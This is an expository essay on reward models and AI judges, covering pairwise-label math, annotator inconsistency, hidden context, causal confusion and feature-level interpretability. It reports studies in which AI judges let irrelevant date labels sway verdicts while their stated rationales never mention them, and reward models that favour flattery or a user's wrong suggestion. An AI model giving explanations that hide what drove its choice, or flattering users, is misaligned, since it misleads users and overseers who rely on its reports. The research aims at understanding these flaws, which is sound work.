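Shopping with five listed attributes is again a favourable case. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare written answers and give a brief reason. They attached false labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the text. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. Neither model ever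 mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also reports that such labels changed verdicts and never appeared in the rationales.

If a date label changes three verdicts in ten, a judge that knows exactly what moved its choices should sometimes mention the label, though it need not do so for the other seven. Two of the six models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, did so, citing the date in 46% and 57% of their rationales for factual answers, respectively. For creative writing, they cited it in 0% and 5%, although it still shifted their choices by about 30 points. All six models are now old, so newer judges may do better or worse.

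*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes testing a judge by changing something irrelevant outside the answer and checking whether the verdict and explanation both stay the same. A judge that fails is plainly unreliable, but one that passes could still give accuracy as the reason for a verdict that depended on length, because the test changes neither the accuracy nor the length of the answer.

Wu also tested choice blindness in 15 models by telling them, without any pressure, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, so they could have looked it up. When Wu had the models first give a choice without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Six models still corrected nearly all of them, perhaps by rereading the two answers.

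A rationale can also describe the options correctly without explaining the verdict. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. They excluded two models that strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Among the rest, pairs of judges who disagreed about the winner still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Among seven human raters judging 21 disputed cases, agreement was 92.8% on attributes but 57.6% on the winner.

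Cao and colleagues then fitted weights to each model's choices. Each model's weights were nearly the same when fitted to different halves of the data, but the average correlation between two models' weights was only 0.61. In Dietrich and List's terms, the judges mostly agree about which properties the answers have but differ in their weighing relations. They agree less about some properties that matter a lot, such as factual accuracy, on which judges who picked different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time. Still, "B is more specific" may be true, and every judge may accept it, including those that chose A. Cao and colleagues didn't ask the models to state their weights, so the study doesn't show whether they could.

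### When annotators judge the same pair again

If annotators have one stable reason for each label, they should usually make the same choice when they see the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked. Only one of the answers used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

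| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Suppose an annotator has a usual verdict on each pair and gives it with probability $q$ each time, independently. Her two choices on the same pair match if both are usual or both are unusual, which has probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 68% corresponds to $q = 0.8$, so about one label in five would go against her usual verdict. For "slightly better" $q$ would be about 0.71, and for "much better" about 0.85.

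Some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals, because participants could answer "about the same", which counts as a mismatch. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical answers are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. They left the slight preferences out when testing their model because they considered them unreliable.

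Some people who change their verdict may have been careless or had no preference, but others may have had a real reason each time. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow the properties that motivate a person to change with the situation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests that people may not call to mind everything they value in each judgement, especially when little depends on it. An annotator who picks A on Monday for the dose limit and B on Thursday for its warmth has given conflicting labels, but she had a reason for each, and her weighing relation may not have changed.

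A developer who averages her labels would record a weak preference, which doesn't match her judgement on either day. Even if she gives the same label twice, her reasons may differ. She could pick A on Monday because of the limit and on Thursday because it is short.

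## How a reward model learns from labels that give no reasons

Developers train reward models on labels, even though annotators can give the same label for different reasons. The training procedure is short enough to write out in full, so we can check whether any step uses an annotator's reasons.

### From a label to a score

When a developer builds a reward model from a language model, the original layers, apart from the last, turn a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers, $\phi(x, y)$. Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 4,096 for one well-known model, LLaMA 7B. The new last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score:

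$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the list of weights. Nobody decides in advance that one of the 4,096 numbers will stand for length and another for accuracy. Training adjusts the layers that produce the numbers as well as the weights.

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, then gives the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

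Suppose the reward model gives Answer A a score of 1.2 and Answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. The loss for each label is the negative log-likelihood of the annotator's choice, which is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37, if she picks A and $-\ln 0.31$, or 1.17, if she picks B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all the labels.

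To see which way a label pushes the scores, we differentiate the loss $L$ with respect to each of them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x, y^+)} = -(1 - p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x, y^-)} = 1 - p.$$

Training moves against these slopes, so it raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. With $p = 0.69$ and a step size of 0.1, the scores would become 1.231 and 0.369 if we could change them directly. A label that the model already predicts with 99% probability hardly changes the scores.

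In fact, training can change the scores only by changing the network. For the last layer, with step size $\alpha$, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta\eta = \alpha\,(1 - p)\,\big[\phi(x, y^+) - \phi(x, y^-)\big].$$

Each weight changes in proportion to how much the number it multiplies differs between the two answers. If one of those numbers tracked shortness and another tracked whether the answer states the limit, both weights would rise, whichever feature the annotator cared about. Her choice determines only which answer gets the plus sign in the expression, which has no term for her reason.

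Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the neural version of this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted it for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily specify it. They paid contractors to compare one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Some earlier researchers had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues instead had a network learn the reward directly from what happened in the clips, and with about an hour of human feedback they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. But because the network learned its own features, nobody could read off which named features had large weights, as they could with hand-coded ones.

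### What the labels fix and what they leave open

If we add 100 to the scores of both painkiller answers, the difference is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.37. We can add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses a definition from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), under which two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same best chatbot under the usual training objective. But we can't conclude from a score of 3 for a poem and 1.2 for some medical advice that the poem is the better answer.

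The labels can determine even less about the scores if annotators compare only some pairs of answers to a prompt. Suppose they compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. We could then add 5 to the scores of both C and D and fit the labels equally well. A neural network will still rank all four, because it scores them with the same weights, but no label supports its ranking of A against C.

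In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this property of a dataset its connectivity. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82% right. The model trained on SHP, a dataset with high connectivity to the test pairs, got 78%. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets, which had much lower connectivity, got 74% and 75%, although they produced larger score gaps than the SHP model. Another reward model labelled the test pairs, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

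The size of a score gap also depends on how noisy we assume annotators to be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, write a version of the formula with a constant $c$ that multiplies the difference:

$$p = \sigma\big(c\,[r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)]\big).$$

With $c = 1$, a pair in which 69% of annotators choose A needs a gap of 0.8. If we assume noisier annotators and set $c = 0.5$, it needs a gap of 1.6. We can't determine from the labels which value of $c$ is right.

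Even the ratio of two score gaps depends on the assumed formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the comparison is. For a score gap $z$, the predicted probability is then $0.9\,\sigma(z) + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95%. Under the plain formula, $\sigma(z)$, a pair that annotators split 90 to 10 has a gap 2.7 times as large as a pair they split 69 to 31. Under the 10% assumption, it is 3.1 times as large.

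A score gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, given an assumption about noise, but not necessarily how much better that answer is. If two answers differ only in a misspelt word, 99% of annotators might pick the correct one, which implies a gap of 4.6, though the misspelling hardly matters. A choice between two treatments could matter a great deal and still split annotators 60 to 40, which implies a gap of 0.4.

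Developers do use the gap as a measure of confidence. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) train a small model on some human labels, have it label the remaining pairs, and weight each pair by $2(p - 0.5)$. The painkiller pair would get a weight of 0.38. With human labels for 30% of the data, their method scored higher on a separate reward model than training with human labels for all of it. This may be because the weighting discounts close calls, where human labels are least consistent.

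### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley–Terry model restricts which patterns of choice the scores can reproduce. If annotators prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, the scores imply that they prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time. Real annotators might prefer A to C only 60% of the time, perhaps because they compare A and C in a different way.

Pukdee and colleagues ask what training recovers in such cases. If a fraction $\omega$ of annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, the average loss on that pair is

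$$-\omega \ln p - (1 - \omega)\ln(1 - p),$$

which is smallest when $p = \omega$. But each score appears in many pairs, and it may be impossible to make $p$ equal $\omega$ in all of them. They prove that training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest overall to the real choice frequencies. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compared it.

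In the example above, with equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores give the following predictions.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | 65% |
| B and C | 67% | 56% |
| A and C | 60% | 70% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more labels wouldn't correct them. Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 131,072 comparisons. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't, even though training found the best-fitting scores about equally well in both cases.

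They also find that the formula is certain to fit when, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from separate sources and neither depends on the other. A developer can arrange this by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. The fit is doubtful if someone produces the better answer by editing the worse one. This is a problem for anyone interested in reasons, because an outsider could most easily tell why one answer won if the two differed by a single edit.

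### Pooling people who have different reasons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already studied one common way for the assumptions to fail. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. In most datasets, this includes the annotator's identity, her mood and the instruction she was following.

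Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the students who give feedback come from high-income families, and, to add invented numbers, that the two kinds of answer are worth this much to them:

| | Worth to a high-income student | Worth to a low-income student | Average worth | Share who prefer it |
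|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about the grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Answer about something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The reward model gives the other answer a score 1.39 higher, although the answer about the grant is worth five times as much on average. If the grant were worth only 2 to a low-income student, the answer about it would be worth 0.4 on average, and the other answer would be better by this standard. But every student would still make the same choices, so the labels would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average worth from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that the average is always the right standard, and they warn that catering to a minority with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

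The low-income students have an excellent reason for their choice, but in the pooled data their labels look the same as mistakes. A developer who sees an 80–20 split can't tell whether the labellers all share one reason and sometimes misjudge, or whether a fifth of them have a different reason and never misjudge.

A reward model trained on a mixed group's labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, with a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. The resulting ranking can be surprising. Suppose the painkiller case also has an Answer C, which, like B, omits the limit and is between A and B in warmth. Of 100 annotators, 55 put accuracy first and use warmth to break ties, so they rank the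 answers A, B, C. The other 45 care only about warmth and rank them B, C, A.

A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C, so it averages 55%. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so it averages 72.5%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, and the chatbot learns to leave out the limit. Without C, A would have scored higher than B.

The 55 could prevent this by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give annotators this incentive to lie. A label from an annotator who did this would reflect her strategy, not her opinion of the two answers.

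Researchers tested the effects of pooling labels on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Some annotators had clear instructions to pick the more helpful answer and others to pick the more harmless one, but the combined data didn't record which instruction each had followed. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

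Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version of their method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels, and only 53% with both. A low figure is a sign that something outside the text is affecting the labels, but it doesn't identify what. In another version, judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced the share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%.

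### What a single score assumes about value

A trained reward model is a function of the prompt and the answer, so its score supervenes on the text, meaning that identical text always gets an identical score. If a developer enters the same answer twice, the difference in scores is zero and the predicted probability that either copy is preferred is one half. This agrees with the proof that neither of two duplicates is better.

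But text is a much narrower base than philosophers have in mind when they say that value supervenes on features. "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer to the question about South Africa's president until 2018 and wrong afterwards. A reward model can't score it differently in the two periods unless the prompt includes the date. It also can't give an answer one score for a frightened patient and another for a pharmacist if both type the same question. And supervenience doesn't guarantee that the score reflects anything that makes an answer better, as with the verdicts filled in by rolling a die.

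The reward model also scores each answer independently of its rival. This fits Bosco's account, on which each thing has its own amount of goodness, and excludes Temkin's Essentially Comparative View. This restriction still allows features to interact within an answer and with the prompt, so a network can learn that a joke improves a wedding speech and spoils a eulogy. But it can't count a missing warning against an answer only when the rival contains one.

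Finally, numerical scores put all the answers to a prompt in a single order, but Zhang and colleagues observe that people's judgements may not have one. Two answers can have tied scores, but they can't be on a par in Chang's sense. Treating parity as a probability close to 50% fails when one answer is slightly improved. Suppose annotators split evenly between two very different poems, the first of which contains a misprint, and 95% of them prefer a corrected version of the first poem to the original. The even split gives the two original poems equal scores, so the model must predict that 95% would also prefer the corrected poem to the second one, although correcting a misprint would hardly settle a choice between two such different poems.

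The way researchers collect labels can also hide parity. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good, and the loss for such a pair is smallest when the reward model gives both clips the same score. Contractors could also say they couldn't compare the clips, but the researchers left those pairs out of the data.

A single order also rules out cycles, but pooling annotators' preferences can create them even if no individual's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, each for a good reason. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If they compare A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the best fit ranks A above B above C and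 implies that 74% prefer A to C, although two-thirds prefer C. That ranking would result from how often the developer chose to show each pair.

### Scoring the two answers together

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by giving the network both answers at once and training it to predict which one the annotator picked. This joint model's prediction depends on both answers, so a missing warning can affect it in one comparison but not in another. The model can also reproduce cyclic preferences, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

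Zhang and colleagues describe two drawbacks of a joint model, which takes both answers as input. It needs 45 runs to compare every pair among ten answers, while a model that scores answers separately needs only ten runs to rank them. Its prediction may also change when the answers swap places in the input. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A joint model can predict that people will prefer one of two identical texts, which can't happen when each text is scored separately. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results would remove the problem but double the number of runs.

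Zhang and colleagues' own model is a compromise. It encodes each answer separately, as a vector $v$ and not a single score, and then combines the vectors. In two dimensions, we can picture the answers as arrows, and the quantity that replaces the score difference is

$$s(i, j) = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, and two identical answers give zero, so each of two duplicates has a 50% chance of being preferred. If three arrows of length one point 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with $s = \sin 120° \approx 0.87$, a probability of about 70%, and the third beats the first. If every arrow instead has the form $(r, c)$ with the same $c$, then $s = c(r_i - r_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model again.

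On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues constructed to contain cycles, their model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle right, so 63% is close to the best a Bradley–Terry model could do, although Zhang and colleagues compare these results to random guessing. The experiment shows what each kind of model can represent, not how often real preferences form cycles. Their model also did better on a general benchmark, by 7.4 points when built from a small language model and by 1.3 points when built from a larger one. Some of that gain may come from the greater flexibility of a vector rather than from handling cycles.

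Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a limitation of this approach. Suppose a fourth answer is plainly better than all three answers in the cycle. With two dimensions, no arrow can represent it, because an arrow beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and the three arrows are spread around the whole circle. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their solution is to add an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term:

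$$s(i, j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j,$$

where $W$ is a matrix that makes the second term change sign when the answers swap places. The excellent answer can then win by having a high $r$. The improvement over both earlier models on a newer benchmark was modest, at 1.23% in the example they highlight.

All these models still turn a pair of texts into one probability and learn from the same kind of label. They therefore treat an even split the same way whether the annotators found two answers equally good, found them on a par, or disagreed because they had different reasons.

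## Which features a trained reward model relies on

Annotators may choose the same label for different reasons, but a trained reward model applies one fixed function to every answer. There is therefore a definite fact about which features raise or lower its scores, though the training labels may not determine which features those are.

### Rival weights that fit the same labels

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is correct and long, while the other is incorrect and short. A simple reward model gives an answer $w_c$ points for being correct and $w_l$ points for being long, so the preferred answer always scores $w_c + w_l$ points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, any two weights that add up to 2 give every label the same probability, $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88.

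In the painkiller case, the correct answer, A, is the shorter one, so its lead over B is $w_c - w_l$.

| Weights on correctness and length | Probability of each training label | Probability that A is preferred to B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Even if every annotator chose answers for their correctness, a reward model that relies only on length would pass a test on new pairs from the same source, because the longer answer would be correct in those pairs, as it was in the training pairs.

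The weights that training arrives at can depend on how the network represents each feature. Suppose training adjusts only the last layer, both weights start at zero, and the numbers for correctness and length each differ by 1 between the two answers. Training then moves the weights towards (1, 1). If the annotators' judgements stay the same but the network records length on a scale twice as large, the weight on length grows twice as fast and also multiplies a number twice as big. Length then contributes 1.6 of the 2 points and correctness only 0.4, so the model gives A a 23% chance of being preferred.

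A few exceptions in the data would help, but a developer could easily fail to notice that a model ignored them. If the correct answer were the shorter one in 5 pairs out of 100, a model that always preferred the longer answer would still get 95% of the pairs right.

### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right. A program trained to get the coin may learn only to run to the right.

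In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. They produced the preference labels with a formula, so they knew which features determined each label. They trained reward models on 52,326 pairs of robot movements, then trained robots to maximize the learned reward. For comparison, they trained other robots on the formula itself.

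| Task | Test pairs the reward model got right | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward is higher when the spoon is closer to the mouth. Nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) falls as the spoon gets closer. The reward model learned to favour a low signed distance. A spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth has a signed distance of −10, lower than the 0 at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

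The fault lay in the learned reward, not in the robots' own training. The learned reward gave the badly behaved feeding robot 277 points and the well-behaved one 124, whereas the true formula gave them −27 and 129. In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that the true formula doesn't use, such as joint speeds. The robot then behaved much better, although the reward model's test accuracy rose only slightly. So high test accuracy is weak evidence about which features a reward model uses.

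Here the researchers could write down the reason for every label, but training on more than 50,000 labels did not recover it. The failures appeared when the robots reached situations that the training pairs hardly covered. Chatbots can also reach such situations, because developers train them to find the highest-scoring answers.

### Length, lists, flattery and confidence

The simplest way to check whether a reward model relies on a feature of chatbot answers is to measure the feature and see whether scores rise with it. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters. But long answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model may score them highly for that information rather than for their length.

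In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied the length of answers while keeping correctness fixed. For each school maths question, they took a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without padding.

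None of the five models tested met this standard. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. On a broad set of other answers, one of these newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.27. An analyst who looked only at that correlation would have concluded that the model rewards length, and missed the penalty for padding.

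The same study found a strong bias against hedging. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model had got right without it. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Unlike maths questions, most questions people ask chatbots don't have answers that anyone can check, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with human judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and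 vagueness.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. This rate shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A model that added only a hundredth of a point for a list would choose the list every time if nothing else differed, but the list would almost never change its choice between two ordinary answers.

The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the individual pairs, which shows that similar overall rates can hide disagreement. The models may have favoured flattery in different pairs than people did, or responded to something else that changed when the answers were rewritten. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the human judges.

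Some of these habits probably came from the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These percentages don't show whether the annotators cared about lists or jargon, because the answers also differed in other ways.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs, with jargon, vagueness or another of the five features added to the losing answer. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. As with length, however, training a model to penalise a feature does not teach it when the feature matters. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did.

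### Editing one feature and watching the score

These experiments tested features the researchers chose in advance. A developer who wants to know why one answer outscored another may not know which features to test.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose explanations and use the reward model itself to check them. The method works as follows:

1. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher. It proposes several short explanations, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."
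2. For each explanation, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited answers. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.
4. The researchers train the explainer to favour explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

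The explainer first learned the format by training on explanations written by GPT-4o. After further training on test results, it could explain new pairs without making any edits.

The researchers evaluated the method on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. Depending on the reward model and the trained explainer, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests. GPT-4o's own explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, and those from an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes passed 19% to 23% of the time. Passing both tests is only moderate evidence for a single explanation, because a quarter of explanations would pass by chance if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score.

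A separate test measured whether the explanations fit the answers. A language model read each explanation and picked the answer that the explanation described better. For one reward model, the language model picked the higher-scoring answer 91.6% of the time, but only 48.4% of the same explainer's explanations passed both editing tests. So many explanations identified a real difference between the answers that may have had little to do with the score.

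Edits give better evidence than correlations because they test how changing an answer affects its score. Their main weakness is that it is hard to change only one feature. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer is muddled, at one point implying that cattle have wings. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the beginning. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit also made the answer clearer and more accurate, so the increase may not be due to directness.

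To reduce the effect of GPT-4o's style on the comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues had it rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of that style would be present in both. This doesn't help when adding the feature also adds something else. If a developer added the dose limit to Answer B and its score rose, the reward model might be responding to the limit or merely to the presence of a definite number. Adding a wrong dose instead would help to distinguish these explanations.

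The measured effects of individual features also need not add up to the difference in score between two answers. When a user asked whether a MacBook has three or four legs, one answer scored 6.7 points more than another. Three explanations passed both tests, and adding the three features separately raised the weaker answer's score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points. These add up to 12.8, nearly twice the gap. Removing the second feature from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points, perhaps because the rest of the answer already had the same effect. So the number of points a feature adds may depend on the answer it appears in.

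### Reading features inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on the vector of numbers that a reward model's last layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for length. Let $h$ be an answer's vector and $p$ this direction, scaled to length one. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

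$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

In the oldest model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a different kind of answer from those used to find the direction. Average accuracy across the five models barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. So the direction accounted for much of the oldest model's preference for longer answers, and for little else that it needed to judge answers accurately.

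The same method failed for agreement with the user, because removing that direction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. A holist about reasons would expect this. Whether agreeing with a user makes an answer better depends on whether the user is right, so a single adjustment for agreement will be wrong in some cases.

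To find a direction this way, researchers need to know which feature they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector using a few of many thousands of features, provides a list of candidates. Researchers can often name a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around one. They trained the autoencoder on vectors from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, taken at the ends of sentences. It has 16 features for every number in the vector, so a vector of 4,096 numbers gives 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are active at once. SARM discards the later layers of the language model and computes the score directly from the features:

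$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight, which training learns from ordinary preference labels. Anyone can therefore break a score down exactly into the contributions of at most 192 features. One feature with a negative weight is active in passages about stealing credit cards and deleting evidence of hacking.

The arithmetic is exact, but the feature names are guesses that GPT-4o made after reading passages that activated each feature. It described feature 60427 as concerning communication, privacy and ethics, and the researchers labelled it "Ethical considerations". One of the three passages they print for it warns against asking for sensitive information by email, but another only invites the user to ask further questions. The feature may partly track polite closing remarks, in which case its positive weight rewards those remarks as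 well as attention to ethics.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues also multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of scores for all other answers hardly changed. Since the score is a weighted sum, changing a feature's weight always changes the scores of answers that activate it. The experiment therefore tests which answers activate the feature. The test is imperfect because bad answers to safety questions were grouped with all the other answers, so a rise in their scores could have gone unnoticed.

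SARM scored 73.6 on a general benchmark, compared with 68.4 for a version whose autoencoder started from random values, so the features the autoencoder had learned seem useful for predicting preferences. But this isn't evidence about existing reward models, because SARM is a new one designed to be readable. It also learns from the same kind of labels as they do. If every preferred answer in its training data were both correct and long, it could put its weight on a length feature, though a developer would have a better chance of noticing.

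In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use an autoencoder to select features before they train the scoring part. They compare how often each feature is active in preferred answers and in rejected ones, and keep the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction. For each of these 256 features, they measure how far an answer's vector points in the feature's direction, and a small network turns the measurements into a score.

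The method selects features by how well they correlate with the labels, so it would be as likely to select length as correctness if the two always occurred together. A comparison with random directions gives another reason for doubt.

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |

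The selected features improve accuracy on all three datasets, but only by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Random directions have no nameable meaning, but they still capture most of the information the network needs. So SparseRM's high accuracy doesn't show that it relies on the features researchers would name when explaining it. To show that, someone would have to vary those features one at a time and measure how the scores change, as with edits to the text.

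### Explaining a score and justifying it

Even a correct explanation of a reward model's score may not show why an answer is better. In one case from He and colleagues, a user asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. One answer works through numbered steps and concludes that $v = 24$. The other gives a different wrong number with no working. The reward model scored the first answer 4.8 and the second 2.4.

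RewardExplainer's explanation was that the first answer goes through the solution step by step. Removing the steps lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.3. The explanation passed both tests, so the score probably depends on the steps. But the steps lead to a false conclusion, and one of them contains the mistake. They might help a careful reader find the error, but no test of the reward model could show whether that makes the answer better.

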